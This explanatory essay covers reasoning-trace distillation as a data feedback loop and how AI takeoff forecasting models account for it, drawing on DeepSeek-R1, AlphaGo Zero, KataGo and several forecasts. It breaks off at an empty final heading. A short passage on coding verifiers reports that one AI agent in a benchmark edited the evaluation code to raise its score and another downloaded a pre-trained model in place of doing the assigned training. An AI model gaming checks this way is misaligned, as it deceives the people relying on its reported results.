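# Reasoning-Trace Distillation as a Feedback Loop in Models of AI Takeoff

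## How one model's reasoning becomes the next model's training data

Reasoning-trace distillation means training an AI model on worked solutions written by another model, or by the same model using more compute. It spread among developers of large language models after OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. People who forecast AI progress are interested in it because it looks like a feedback loop, in which a better model writes better solutions and training on them makes a better model.

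Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, code and the web, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions of the next token. Post-training then adapts this base model for use. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and coding, this is usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", the term used in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers.

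Inference is running a trained model without updating its weights, and the computation it takes is called inference compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out a long series of intermediate steps before giving a final answer. These steps are the reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought.

### One problem from start to finish

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, includes a real training example. For positive numbers a₁ to aₙ that add up to 17, let Sₙ be the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only n for which Sₙ is a whole number.

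The problem has a short solution. Each square root is the long side of a right triangle with height 2k − 1 and width aₖ. Placed end to end, these sides form a path that rises 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n² and moves 17 across. The shortest such path is a straight line, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If Sₙ is a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. Since 289 = 17², the only factorization that gives a positive n is 1 × 289, so n² = 144 and n = 12.

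The printed trace is less direct. It starts with the picture of the path, switches to calculus, and reaches √(n⁴ + 289). After a comment that this "seems too simplified", it rechecks each step and substitutes n = 12 into the formula to confirm that the result is 145.

To train a model that writes such traces, DeepSeek had it attempt each question 16 times. A program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Answers in the right format earned a further reward. Each attempt's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach the correct answer, 12. On correctness alone, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct attempts more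 likely. If all 16 fail, every score is zero and the question has no effect on training.

This check covers only the final answer, so a trace that reaches 12 by a bad argument passes. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics questions because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. The verifier is whatever determines whether an answer is right. Here it is an answer key, and in other settings it may be a test suite, a proof checker, the result of a game, or another model's judgement.

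DeepSeek then took the model partway through its training, sampled several answers to each question in a large set, and kept only the correct ones that were readable and didn't mix languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. For an earlier and much smaller batch, the company also had a second model rewrite the remaining solutions in clean prose, and told it not to try solving the problem itself. The finished example for the problem above contains the question, the trace and a tidy solution ending in 12. DeepSeek trained a model on it much as in pretraining, by having the model predict each next token.

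The loop combines two operations, amplification and distillation. Amplification gets better answers from a fixed model by using more computation per answer, through longer reasoning, search or many attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a verifier can pick out the success. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A round consists of amplifying a model, keeping the good outputs and training on them.

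Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on post-training, explains in *Lecture 7* that distillation in the technical sense means training a student to match the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, while in everyday use it means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that distillation in the everyday sense cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already exists. This is true when a student copies a finished, stronger model. It is much less clear when the teacher is the student's own starting point with 16 attempts and an answer key, because that combination can beat every model available at the same running cost. Lambert describes a related method for developers who have no stronger model to copy, in which they give the model a hint, treat the hinted version as the teacher, and train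 the model to do as well without the hint.

How much this helps depends on retention, the share of the amplified model's advantage that the student keeps when it runs without amplification. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems alone and 80% with amplification, and its student solves 60% alone, retention is one half. The benefit also depends on what the student copies. A student trained on full traces avoids the computation used on failed attempts, but it still has to write a long trace each time (DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,000 tokens). To avoid that computation as well, the student would have to reach the answer in fewer steps.

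### The data loop and the research loop

If the student is better than the model it came from, it can solve problems that model could not, and those solutions, such as finding that n is 12, can train a further student. This is the data loop. In the research loop, a better model does better AI research, which produces a better model. For example, it might come up with a better scoring rule than the one DeepSeek used, or work out why training stalled.

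The data loop uses up inference compute, unsolved problems and reliable verifiers, and it can run while humans still do all the research. The research loop needs good ideas and the computation to test them. The two overlap, though, because an AI that writes thousands of new coding problems with tests attached is doing research whose product is data. Forecasters have often counted data generation as part of AI research. *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a "software feedback loop" and counts synthetic data (training data that an AI model generated at least in part) as software, along with training algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists generating training data, together with writing code and analysing papers, among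 the ways AI already speeds up AI research.

This bookkeeping matters in takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI progress goes as AI takes over AI research. They turn assumptions about chips, researchers, how much AI helps those researchers and the rising difficulty of finding improvements into dates and speeds. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will be much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The time between those dates is roughly the time anyone would have to react. These forecasts can change quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) started from an estimate by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR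 gave a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The update concluded that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. An overall estimate like METR's does not, on its own, separate the contribution of AI that does research from that of AI that writes training data.

### Gwern Branwen's comment

The argument that the data loop deserves separate attention dates to January 2025. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, had treated reasoning models mainly as a change in running costs. At its most expensive setting, OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, cost about $3,000 per task on one test of visual puzzles. The post concluded that the first human-level systems would be too expensive to run in huge numbers, and that their expected arrival date had hardly changed.

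Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI scaling, replied that this left out much of the point of o1, which is to generate training data for the next model rather than to serve customers. Gwern wrote that any session in which o1 eventually reaches the right answer can be stripped of its dead ends and used to train o3. A software developer's blog quoted the reply on 16 January (Willison, 2025).

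Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had often pointed out that even a fairly short search can raise a model to the level of one hundreds or thousands of times larger. Gwern reasoned that transcripts of successful searches therefore resemble data from a model that nobody can yet afford to build. The gains from search alone soon diminish, however. If they did not, he argued, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. Further progress needs a better model to guide the search, and the search has already produced the data to train one. A very expensive model may therefore be worth running even if no customer would pay for it, because each round of training moves some of the cost from running the model to training it. Outsiders may also never see the strongest models.

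Gwern based his view on public scores and the mood of OpenAI's staff, without knowing the company's training methods. Until there is evidence of far transfer, meaning that skill gained on checkable problems carries over to very different tasks, he thought o1-style training might be only "'one weird trick' to juice benchmarks once", followed by a return to the normal pace. Later in the same discussion he said he expected the approach to plateau, because most subjects have nothing like the rules of Go to determine who won. Another commenter also doubted in reply that the gains would generalise as far as OpenAI seemed to expect, but thought that mastering only mathematics and coding this way would still matter enormously for AI progress.

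### Toby Ord on where the computation goes

A month later, the philosopher Toby Ord developed the idea more carefully in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord started from reports that pretraining models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly for lack of good text. Extra inference offered another way to improve performance, and he cited estimates that using ten times the inference compute on a task often helps as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. He argued that the consequences for the world depend on where developers spend that inference.

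If developers spend inference compute at deployment, they need it again for every question. Ord approximates the lifetime compute of a model as N × D + post-training + d × N × I, where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions users ask and I the number of tokens per answer. With his rough figures for a GPT-4-level model (D of 10 trillion, I of 1,000), deployment compute overtakes pretraining compute at 10 billion questions. If answers are ten times longer, this happens at 1 billion. With a hundredfold increase in inference per task, a developer's chips can also handle only 1% as many tasks at once, which would reduce the impact of a new model.

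Inference used during training is different because the developer pays for it only once. In the simpler of the two methods Ord describes, the developer has reasoning models generate many proofs and programs, checks them, and adds the good ones to the pretraining data for a new base model. He thinks something similar could work for essays, by generating many, editing them over several rounds and keeping the best, though the checks would be much weaker. This would let developers start scaling up pretraining again.

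The other way is to alternate amplification and distillation repeatedly. A developer takes a model M₀, amplifies it with a large amount of inference, and trains M₁ to give the amplified model's final answers without the long reasoning. The developer then amplifies M₁ and uses it to train M₂, and so on. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and Ord treats it as a proof of concept. According to a footnote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, M₁ could be a fresh model or M₀ with more training. Rounds might take much less time than the gap between major pretraining runs, and because the developer need not release the intermediate models, governments and the public might not know how far the process had gone.

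Ord acknowledges that the loop may not work for language models. The gains might level off quickly. Each student might need many more weights than the last to learn what its teacher could do. A round might take too long, or the process might need too many rounds, and the engineering problems could take years to solve. In another footnote, he raises the possibility that the loop works in mathematics and coding but fails elsewhere, producing superhuman ability in only a few subjects. In a forecast, gains that levelled off early would appear as Gwern's one-time jump. If rounds were slow, the gains would compound, but too slowly to stand out from ordinary progress. If each student had to be much larger than the last, the loop would depend on the supply of chips.

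The dispute is partly about how the gains change from one round to the next. If each round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice that of the first round, but if the gains hold steady or grow, the total can become very large. Even a data loop that compounds might not need its own term in a takeoff model, because forecasters fit their models to past progress that may already include its effect. Counting it again would make takeoff look too fast. But if the loop grows with inference compute rather than research effort, a model with only a research loop will get the speed of takeoff wrong.

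## AlphaGo Zero as a precedent

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, is a well-documented case of a data loop that ran for many rounds and reached superhuman skill. It plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, learned partly from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself.

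### The algorithm

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). A single neural network with weights θ takes a board position s and outputs a list of probabilities, p, and a number, v. The list has 362 probabilities, one for each possible move (361 points on the board, plus passing). The number v is between −1 and +1 and estimates who will win. A v of 0.2 means that the player to move has about a 60% chance of winning.

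Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and stores them as a branching tree. The search consists of 1,600 simulations. Each one starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest Q + U, until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. Q is the average win estimate of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

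U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here P is the probability the network gave move a, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, the sum covers all moves b from that position, and k controls how widely the search explores. The bonus is large for moves the network rates highly and shrinks each time the search tries them, so the search starts with plausible moves and then concentrates on those that lead to good positions. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the resulting win estimate to the average for each move on the path.

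After 1,600 simulations, the share of visits that each move received becomes a new list of probabilities, π. If the network gave an unusual move only 5%, but the positions that follow it keep looking good, the search might give that move 60% of its visits. According to Silver and colleagues, π usually selects much stronger moves than the network's original probabilities, p. This search is the amplification step, and it takes about 0.4 seconds per move.

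The program plays both sides of a game this way. The rules determine the winner, and every position becomes a training example consisting of the position s, the search's probabilities π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. To vary the games, the program picks each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each option. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives low probabilities.

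Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player won (z = 1), it equals 0.64. The term −πᵀ log p multiplies the logarithm of each of the network's move probabilities by the search's probability for the same move, sums the products and reverses the sign. If the search gave 80% to one move and 20% to another, while the network gave 50% to each, the term is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network also gives 80% and 20%. This term performs the distillation, because it trains the network to produce in one evaluation what the search found in 1,600 simulations. The last term multiplies the sum of the squares of all the weights by a small constant (c = 0.0001), which discourages the network from memorising its examples.

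After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. The best network plays 25,000 games against itself per iteration, and training uses positions sampled from the most recent 500,000 games.

### What the loop achieved

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. Each iteration used 25,000 games, so the run had almost 200 iterations, or one about every 22 minutes. The program became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, running on 4 of Google's AI chips while AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

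Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict the moves in human games. It predicted professionals' moves 54% of the time, against 49% for AlphaGo Zero's network, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day and became much stronger. Copying human games had limited the other network to what the human players knew, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search, which improved whenever its network did.

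A second run used a network about twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The final program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver and colleagues rated several programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. With 5 seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, AlphaGo Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. The researchers tied the scale to results against human champions, because programs that mostly play each other get inflated ratings.

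Without search, the network reached 3,055 by playing its highest-rated move. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord's essay, puts this at roughly the level of a human professional. It is also close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics chips. Training had moved a large amount of computation out of each move and into the weights, but search still added 2,130 points. If search ran at the same speed as in training, 5 seconds allowed about 20,000 simulations.

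Ord says the program plateaued after 40 days, when the network could no longer meaningfully improve its predictions of the search. If so, amplification was still working when progress stopped, but distillation had failed. The search was still far stronger than the network alone, but the network retained almost none of any further advantage. A larger network might have kept learning, though the 40-day run alone cannot establish that.

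Some knowledge was also harder to distil than the rest. Ladders, forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, which surprised its developers. This was probably because following a ladder means checking one move after another, which suits a search better than a single network evaluation.

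### Expert iteration and Christiano's amplification

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes the same loop and calls it expert iteration. The "expert" is a tree search, and the "apprentice" is a network that learns to imitate it and then guides the next search. The first version of the paper came out after DeepMind had submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper but before that paper was published.

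They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. The apprentice first learned from a plain search that used 10,000 simulations per move. After training on 400,000 positions, it won 87 of 162 games against that search without searching, so its retention was about 100%. Distillation also made the next round of amplification much more valuable. When the apprentice guided a new search with the same number of simulations, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network made each search take twice as long, but doubling the plain search's simulations would have won only 56% of games.

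According to Anthony and colleagues, two factors control the speed of the loop. The gap between the apprentice and the improved expert limits how much the apprentice can gain in one round, and the quality of the imitation determines how much of that gap it closes. If Ord is right, AlphaGo Zero plateaued because its imitation fell short. The choice of what to imitate also matters. A network that learned the search's whole distribution over moves was about 50 Elo points stronger than one that learned only the chosen move, although both predicted the search's choice about equally well. Developers who train a language model on reasoning traces usually have only the text the teacher happened to write, which is closer to the weaker target.

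The third statement of the idea came from AI safety. Paul Christiano had proposed the same alternation, but with amplification done by calling a weak model many times, for example to split a question into parts and answer each one. The scheme became known as iterated distillation and amplification. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, posted on 19 October 2017, Christiano called DeepMind's program a proof of concept for it. He wanted to make systems more capable without having to write down a reward that captures everything people care about. If each round of amplification preserved the model's good intentions, the final system would have them too. He did not think tree search in the real world would preserve them, but thought having a model think for longer might.

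Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as converging towards a fixed point of its search, where searching no longer changes the network's choice of move. In principle, this point is perfect play. The 40-day run ended far short of it, since search still added 2,130 Elo points to the network's strength. A data loop can therefore stop either because amplification has nothing left to add or because the student cannot absorb more. A forecaster needs to know which limit applies, because a larger student would help only in the second case.

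### Gains from computation and gains from research

AlphaGo Zero trained without human intervention during a run, so its improvement between the first hour and the last came from applying more computation to a fixed method. A takeoff model that attributes all software gains to research effort cannot account for this improvement. The method came from human research, but DeepMind had to invent it only once.

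People still made choices around the runs. DeepMind used an automatic procedure to tune the search settings on a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again before the 40-day run on the network from the three-day run. It also chose a larger network and a schedule for the size of the training steps. To measure the effect of network design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's design with a newer one from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and combining its separate networks for moves and win estimates added about 600 more. Because the data was identical, these gains came from research on network design.

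AlphaZero, the program's successor, is evidence that the method was general. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied almost the same settings to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They dropped the 400-game test and generated games with the latest network. In chess and shogi, computation replaced most of the work that human experts had spent decades on. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after 4 hours of training, and later played 100 games against it without losing. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

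In those 4 hours, AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The two types are not directly comparable, but inference clearly used most of the compute. Anthony and colleagues likewise spent most of their running time generating data. This can mislead anyone who measures software progress, the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. An analyst who counted only the 64 training chips would greatly overestimate that progress, because the count would omit the 5,000 chips that produced the data. The same mistake is possible with language models if an estimate of training compute leaves out the inference that wrote the training examples.

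KataGo, by contrast, is an example of real software progress in self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced this open-source program, which adds a series of improvements to AlphaZero's approach. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 1.4 GPU-years of computation (about 27 GPUs for 19 days). ELF needed about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much.

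Wu then removed the improvements one at a time in shorter runs, to see how much longer training would take without each of them:

| Improvement removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | 1.37× |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing its effects from the training data | 1.25× |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60× |
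| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Also predicting the final score and who controls each point | 1.65× |
| Features and shortcuts specific to Go | 1.55× |

These factors multiply to about 9. Wu suspected this understates their effect, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributed some of the remaining difference to implementation.

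The first row involves a tradeoff that arises in any data loop. A game provides many examples of good moves but only one result, so learning to predict winners requires many games, while learning better moves requires long searches. KataGo initially used 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and learned moves only from the long searches. This compromise, which a person devised, made every chip that generated data more productive.

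KataGo's later history has mixed the two kinds of gain. In a public run that started in November 2020, volunteers have generated more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's website. Over the same period, developers replaced the search algorithm, introduced larger networks and several new designs, and in August 2026 switched the run to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The latest network is the strongest, but nobody ran the original method alongside it for those six years, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the additional games and how much from the new designs.

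### Where language models differ from Go

Go has exact rules, so a computer can generate as many valid games as it has time for. In a discussion of *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post from before the first reasoning models, one commenter argued that anyone who proposes training a model on its own output should say where the improvement comes from. AlphaZero can improve this way because the tree of possible games contains everything relevant to Go, so exploring more of the tree produces new data. A language model that trains on its own reasoning gets no new information about the outside world, but it learns to reach more quickly what it could already work out. The commenter reported that such training stopped helping after two or three rounds, although this was a remark about older models and not an experiment.

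Mathematics is closest to Go in this respect, because the consequences of a set of axioms depend only on the axioms. Much of coding is similar, since a developer can run a program to see exactly what it does. However, running it won't establish whether customers will want it or how it will behave alongside systems the developer has no copy of. In open-ended work such as advising a company or planning a medical trial, the important facts have to be gathered from the world, and more inference cannot replace them.

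Go also has a verifier that is certain, takes almost no compute, and works at every level of skill. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that someone wins a simulated game even if both players move at random. AlphaGo Zero could therefore learn from its first games. Christiano agreed that the program was better grounded, and more likely to be stable, than his own scheme in general. Proof checkers are just as certain, but they are less helpful for training a weak model. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual reward in theorem proving as a yes-or-no signal on completed proofs. A model that never completes a proof gets no signal, just as a question that DeepSeek's model failed 16 times out of 16 had no effect on its training. A pretrained model, or a supply of easy problems, therefore matters much more in mathematics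 than in Go.

Tests for code can also miss errors, and a capable model may be able to change the tests. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, reports that in a benchmark where AI agents had to train a language model, one agent edited the evaluation code to raise its score, and another downloaded a model that had already received the training the agent was supposed to do. In Go, a player cannot change the rules during a game. In most open-ended work, the verifier is a person, who is slow and expensive, or another model, which may make errors that the student learns to exploit.

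Even a perfect verifier checks only the games that the program plays. KataGo learned from correct results throughout its training, yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how opponents trained specifically to beat it exploited weaknesses that self-play had not exposed. A reasoning model that trains on verified answers could have similar gaps on problems unlike those it generates.

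Another advantage of Go is that AlphaGo Zero could play against itself, so its opponent improved in step, games stayed close to even, and the results were informative at every stage. By contrast, once a model reliably solves every mathematics problem on a fixed list, it has nothing more to learn from their answers. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, deals with this by creating its own training problems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it translated about 1 million problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and trained on a set of 80 million. For a hard problem, it also generates variants and trains on them, so that the easier ones prepare it for the original. With AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

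Mathematics can therefore have something like an improving opponent, but someone or something must pose problems of the right difficulty. A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the Lean statement matches the intended problem or that the problem is worth solving. A coding model can write new tasks for itself if it also writes correct tests. Open-ended work has no clear equivalent of this opponent. Two models could argue about a business plan, but the model that wins the argument might not have the better plan.

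Finally, playing Go is a narrow task. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the results are evidence that one method can learn three games, but they don't test whether skill at chess improves play at shogi. Neither program provides evidence about the far transfer that Gwern Branwen was waiting for.

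## How takeoff models represent software progress and data

DeepMind could follow AlphaGo Zero's progress in Elo points because every game of Go has a result. AI as a whole has no such scale, so most takeoff models measure progress in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency:

E = C × S

If a developer finds methods that train an equally good model with a third of the computation, software efficiency (S) triples. If the developer also uses four times as much computation (C), effective compute (E) is 12 times as large, and a forecaster expects the new model to be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and 12 times the computation. C depends on money, chip factories and electricity, while predicting S requires a theory of how research improves training methods.

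### Research effort and harder ideas

The usual theory comes from the economics of growth. In the form used by Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, it is:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R is research effort, and a is a constant that makes the equation match the recent rate of progress. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

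g = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

The number β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each time software efficiency doubles, the same research team improves it at half the previous percentage rate. The number λ accounts for parallel researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the research effort to double its rate of progress.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research, or the number of times software efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose research effort has doubled once a year and software efficiency 1.2 times a year, both at a steady rate. The extra effort must then exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ × 1 = β × 1.2 and r is 1.2.

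### Why the threshold is 1

While humans do the research, R grows as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, R depends on S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In the simplest case, doubling S doubles R, and λ is 1.

If the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the last one. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. When r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress keeps a constant pace. Each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before when r is 0.8, and 0.89 times as long when r is 1.2.

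These factors look similar, but they compound. If the first doubling takes one month:

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000×) | Time for 20 doublings (about 1,000,000×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 25 months | 164 months |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6.3 months | 8.3 months |

If r is 1.2 and software progress has no limit, infinitely many software doublings would fit into about nine months, so modellers add a ceiling. If r is 0.8, progress slows but never stops, and a steady supply of new chips could still speed it up.

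In these equations, chips can raise software efficiency only through research, either by running experiments or by running AI researchers. The equations omit the kind of gain that AlphaGo Zero made within a single training run. A forecaster who fits them to a period when language models improved in this way will count the gain as a return to research.

### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is a model of the whole economy. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and a general productivity term as inputs. Their output determines capital, compute and automation in the next period, while labour and productivity follow paths that the user sets in advance. None of the three functions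 takes data as an input.

This omission matters because Davidson used a "constant elasticity of substitution" function, in which one setting controls how easily one input can replace another. If two equally important inputs are poor substitutes, with the function's exponent set to −2, an unlimited supply of one raises output by only 41% while the other stays fixed. Scarce inputs therefore hold back production, but only if the model includes them. A forecaster who thinks that good training problems will run short cannot enter this in the Full Takeoff Model directly, and would have to make all software research harder instead.

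Davidson's model gave a median date of 2045 for AI that could perform all cognitive work, and a median of 3.6 years to get there from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the AI Futures Project says that updating the model for this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If training on reasoning traces produced some of that faster progress, its contribution is included in the update as better algorithms.

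GATE, a later model from the research institute Epoch AI, works in much the same way. According to the AI Futures Project, both models divide hardware and software research into many tasks, and effective compute determines how many of those tasks AI can do. The share of automated tasks and the compute for running experiments and AI workers determine the research input. A growth equation like the one above turns this input into software efficiency, and multiplying that by training compute gives effective compute again. No step takes data as an input. With its median settings, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034.

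### Davidson and Houlden's software explosion

Davidson and Houlden define software as everything except additional compute, so it includes data as well as algorithms, fine-tuning, scaffolding (programs that let a model use tools or work in steps) and inference-time techniques like o1. Their simulation begins when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They then hold compute constant to see how far software could progress without more chips.

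Three uncertain quantities drive the results. The first is how much faster software progress becomes at the start, which they put at 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8. This range draws partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall progress ran from 2 to 20 times. The second is r, which they put between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it exceeds 1. The third is the distance to the limits of software, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, a range they call largely guesswork.

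Their model also divides research effort between labour and compute for experiments. Extra AI researchers must share the same chips, so adding them helps less than in the simple case. Each doubling now takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p is a number below 1 that reflects both shared chips and duplicated work. An eightfold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies that p is about 0.3, since 900^0.3 is about 7.7. With that p, and a first doubling that again takes one month, ten doublings take 8.6 months when r is 1.2 and 12.8 months when r is 0.8. This gap is much smaller than in the table, so the initial speed-up matters more than the simple case suggests.

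Davidson and Houlden also reduce r by an equal amount with every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. Progress then accelerates for one order of magnitude if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and for fewer than three if it is 16 away. Across their simulations, they find about a 60% chance that software alone produces more than three years' worth of recent AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten years' worth. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of overall progress corresponds to six years of software progress.

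They acknowledge that they do not model how AI improves software, such as how it chooses between generating synthetic data and designing new algorithms. Instead, they extrapolate from how much research effort it has taken to double efficiency. This can bias r. Suppose that over some period research effort doubled 8 times and software efficiency doubled 10 times, which gives an r of 1.25. If 2 of those 10 doublings came from using more and more chips to produce training data, research produced only 8, and r is 1. Software progress at fixed compute would accelerate if r were 1.25 but not if it were 1.

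A takeoff model in which research effort drives software progress could also underestimate the data loop's gains after automation, because the loop can continue on a fixed number of chips. Correcting this bias requires estimates of what drives software progress and a separate equation for data.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 breaks research down further. It tracks two skills, writing code and "research taste", which is the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and learn from the results. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, which combines coding labour with compute for experiments. Software efficiency then follows the growth equation above.

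The model's first main milestone is the Automated Coder, AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers in taste and makes human researchers obsolete. Later milestones include Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

After full automation, coding matters less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Progress then depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, progress accelerates from taste alone when m is greater than β, so m/β plays the role of r. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8, compared with Davidson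 and Houlden's median of 1.2. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. Takeoff can still be fast in the other simulations because the model also includes growth in compute.

The AI Futures Project's model splits a company's chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running automated coders, with no separate share for generating data. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, writes that the model implicitly assumes progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Under this assumption, if AI speeds up research tenfold, data also improves ten times as fast, even if the company has no more chips to generate it and cannot check it more reliably. The assumption also rules out data continuing to improve while research stalls.

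Lifland thinks data could turn out to be more or less of a constraint than this. He guesses that modelling data would lengthen the forecasts a bit, at least where synthetic data is hard to rely on completely. He moved his median date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown errors in the model. He didn't say how much of the delay was due to data.

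Daniel Kokotajlo, his co-forecaster, raised a related problem with the trend that anchors the model, the growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR. This growth has been faster since 2024. Kokotajlo thought one plausible reason was that companies had started to scale up reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning doesn't change C, so any gain appears in S, and a forecaster may then project a temporary gain far into the future.

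### Data in the AI 2027 compute forecast

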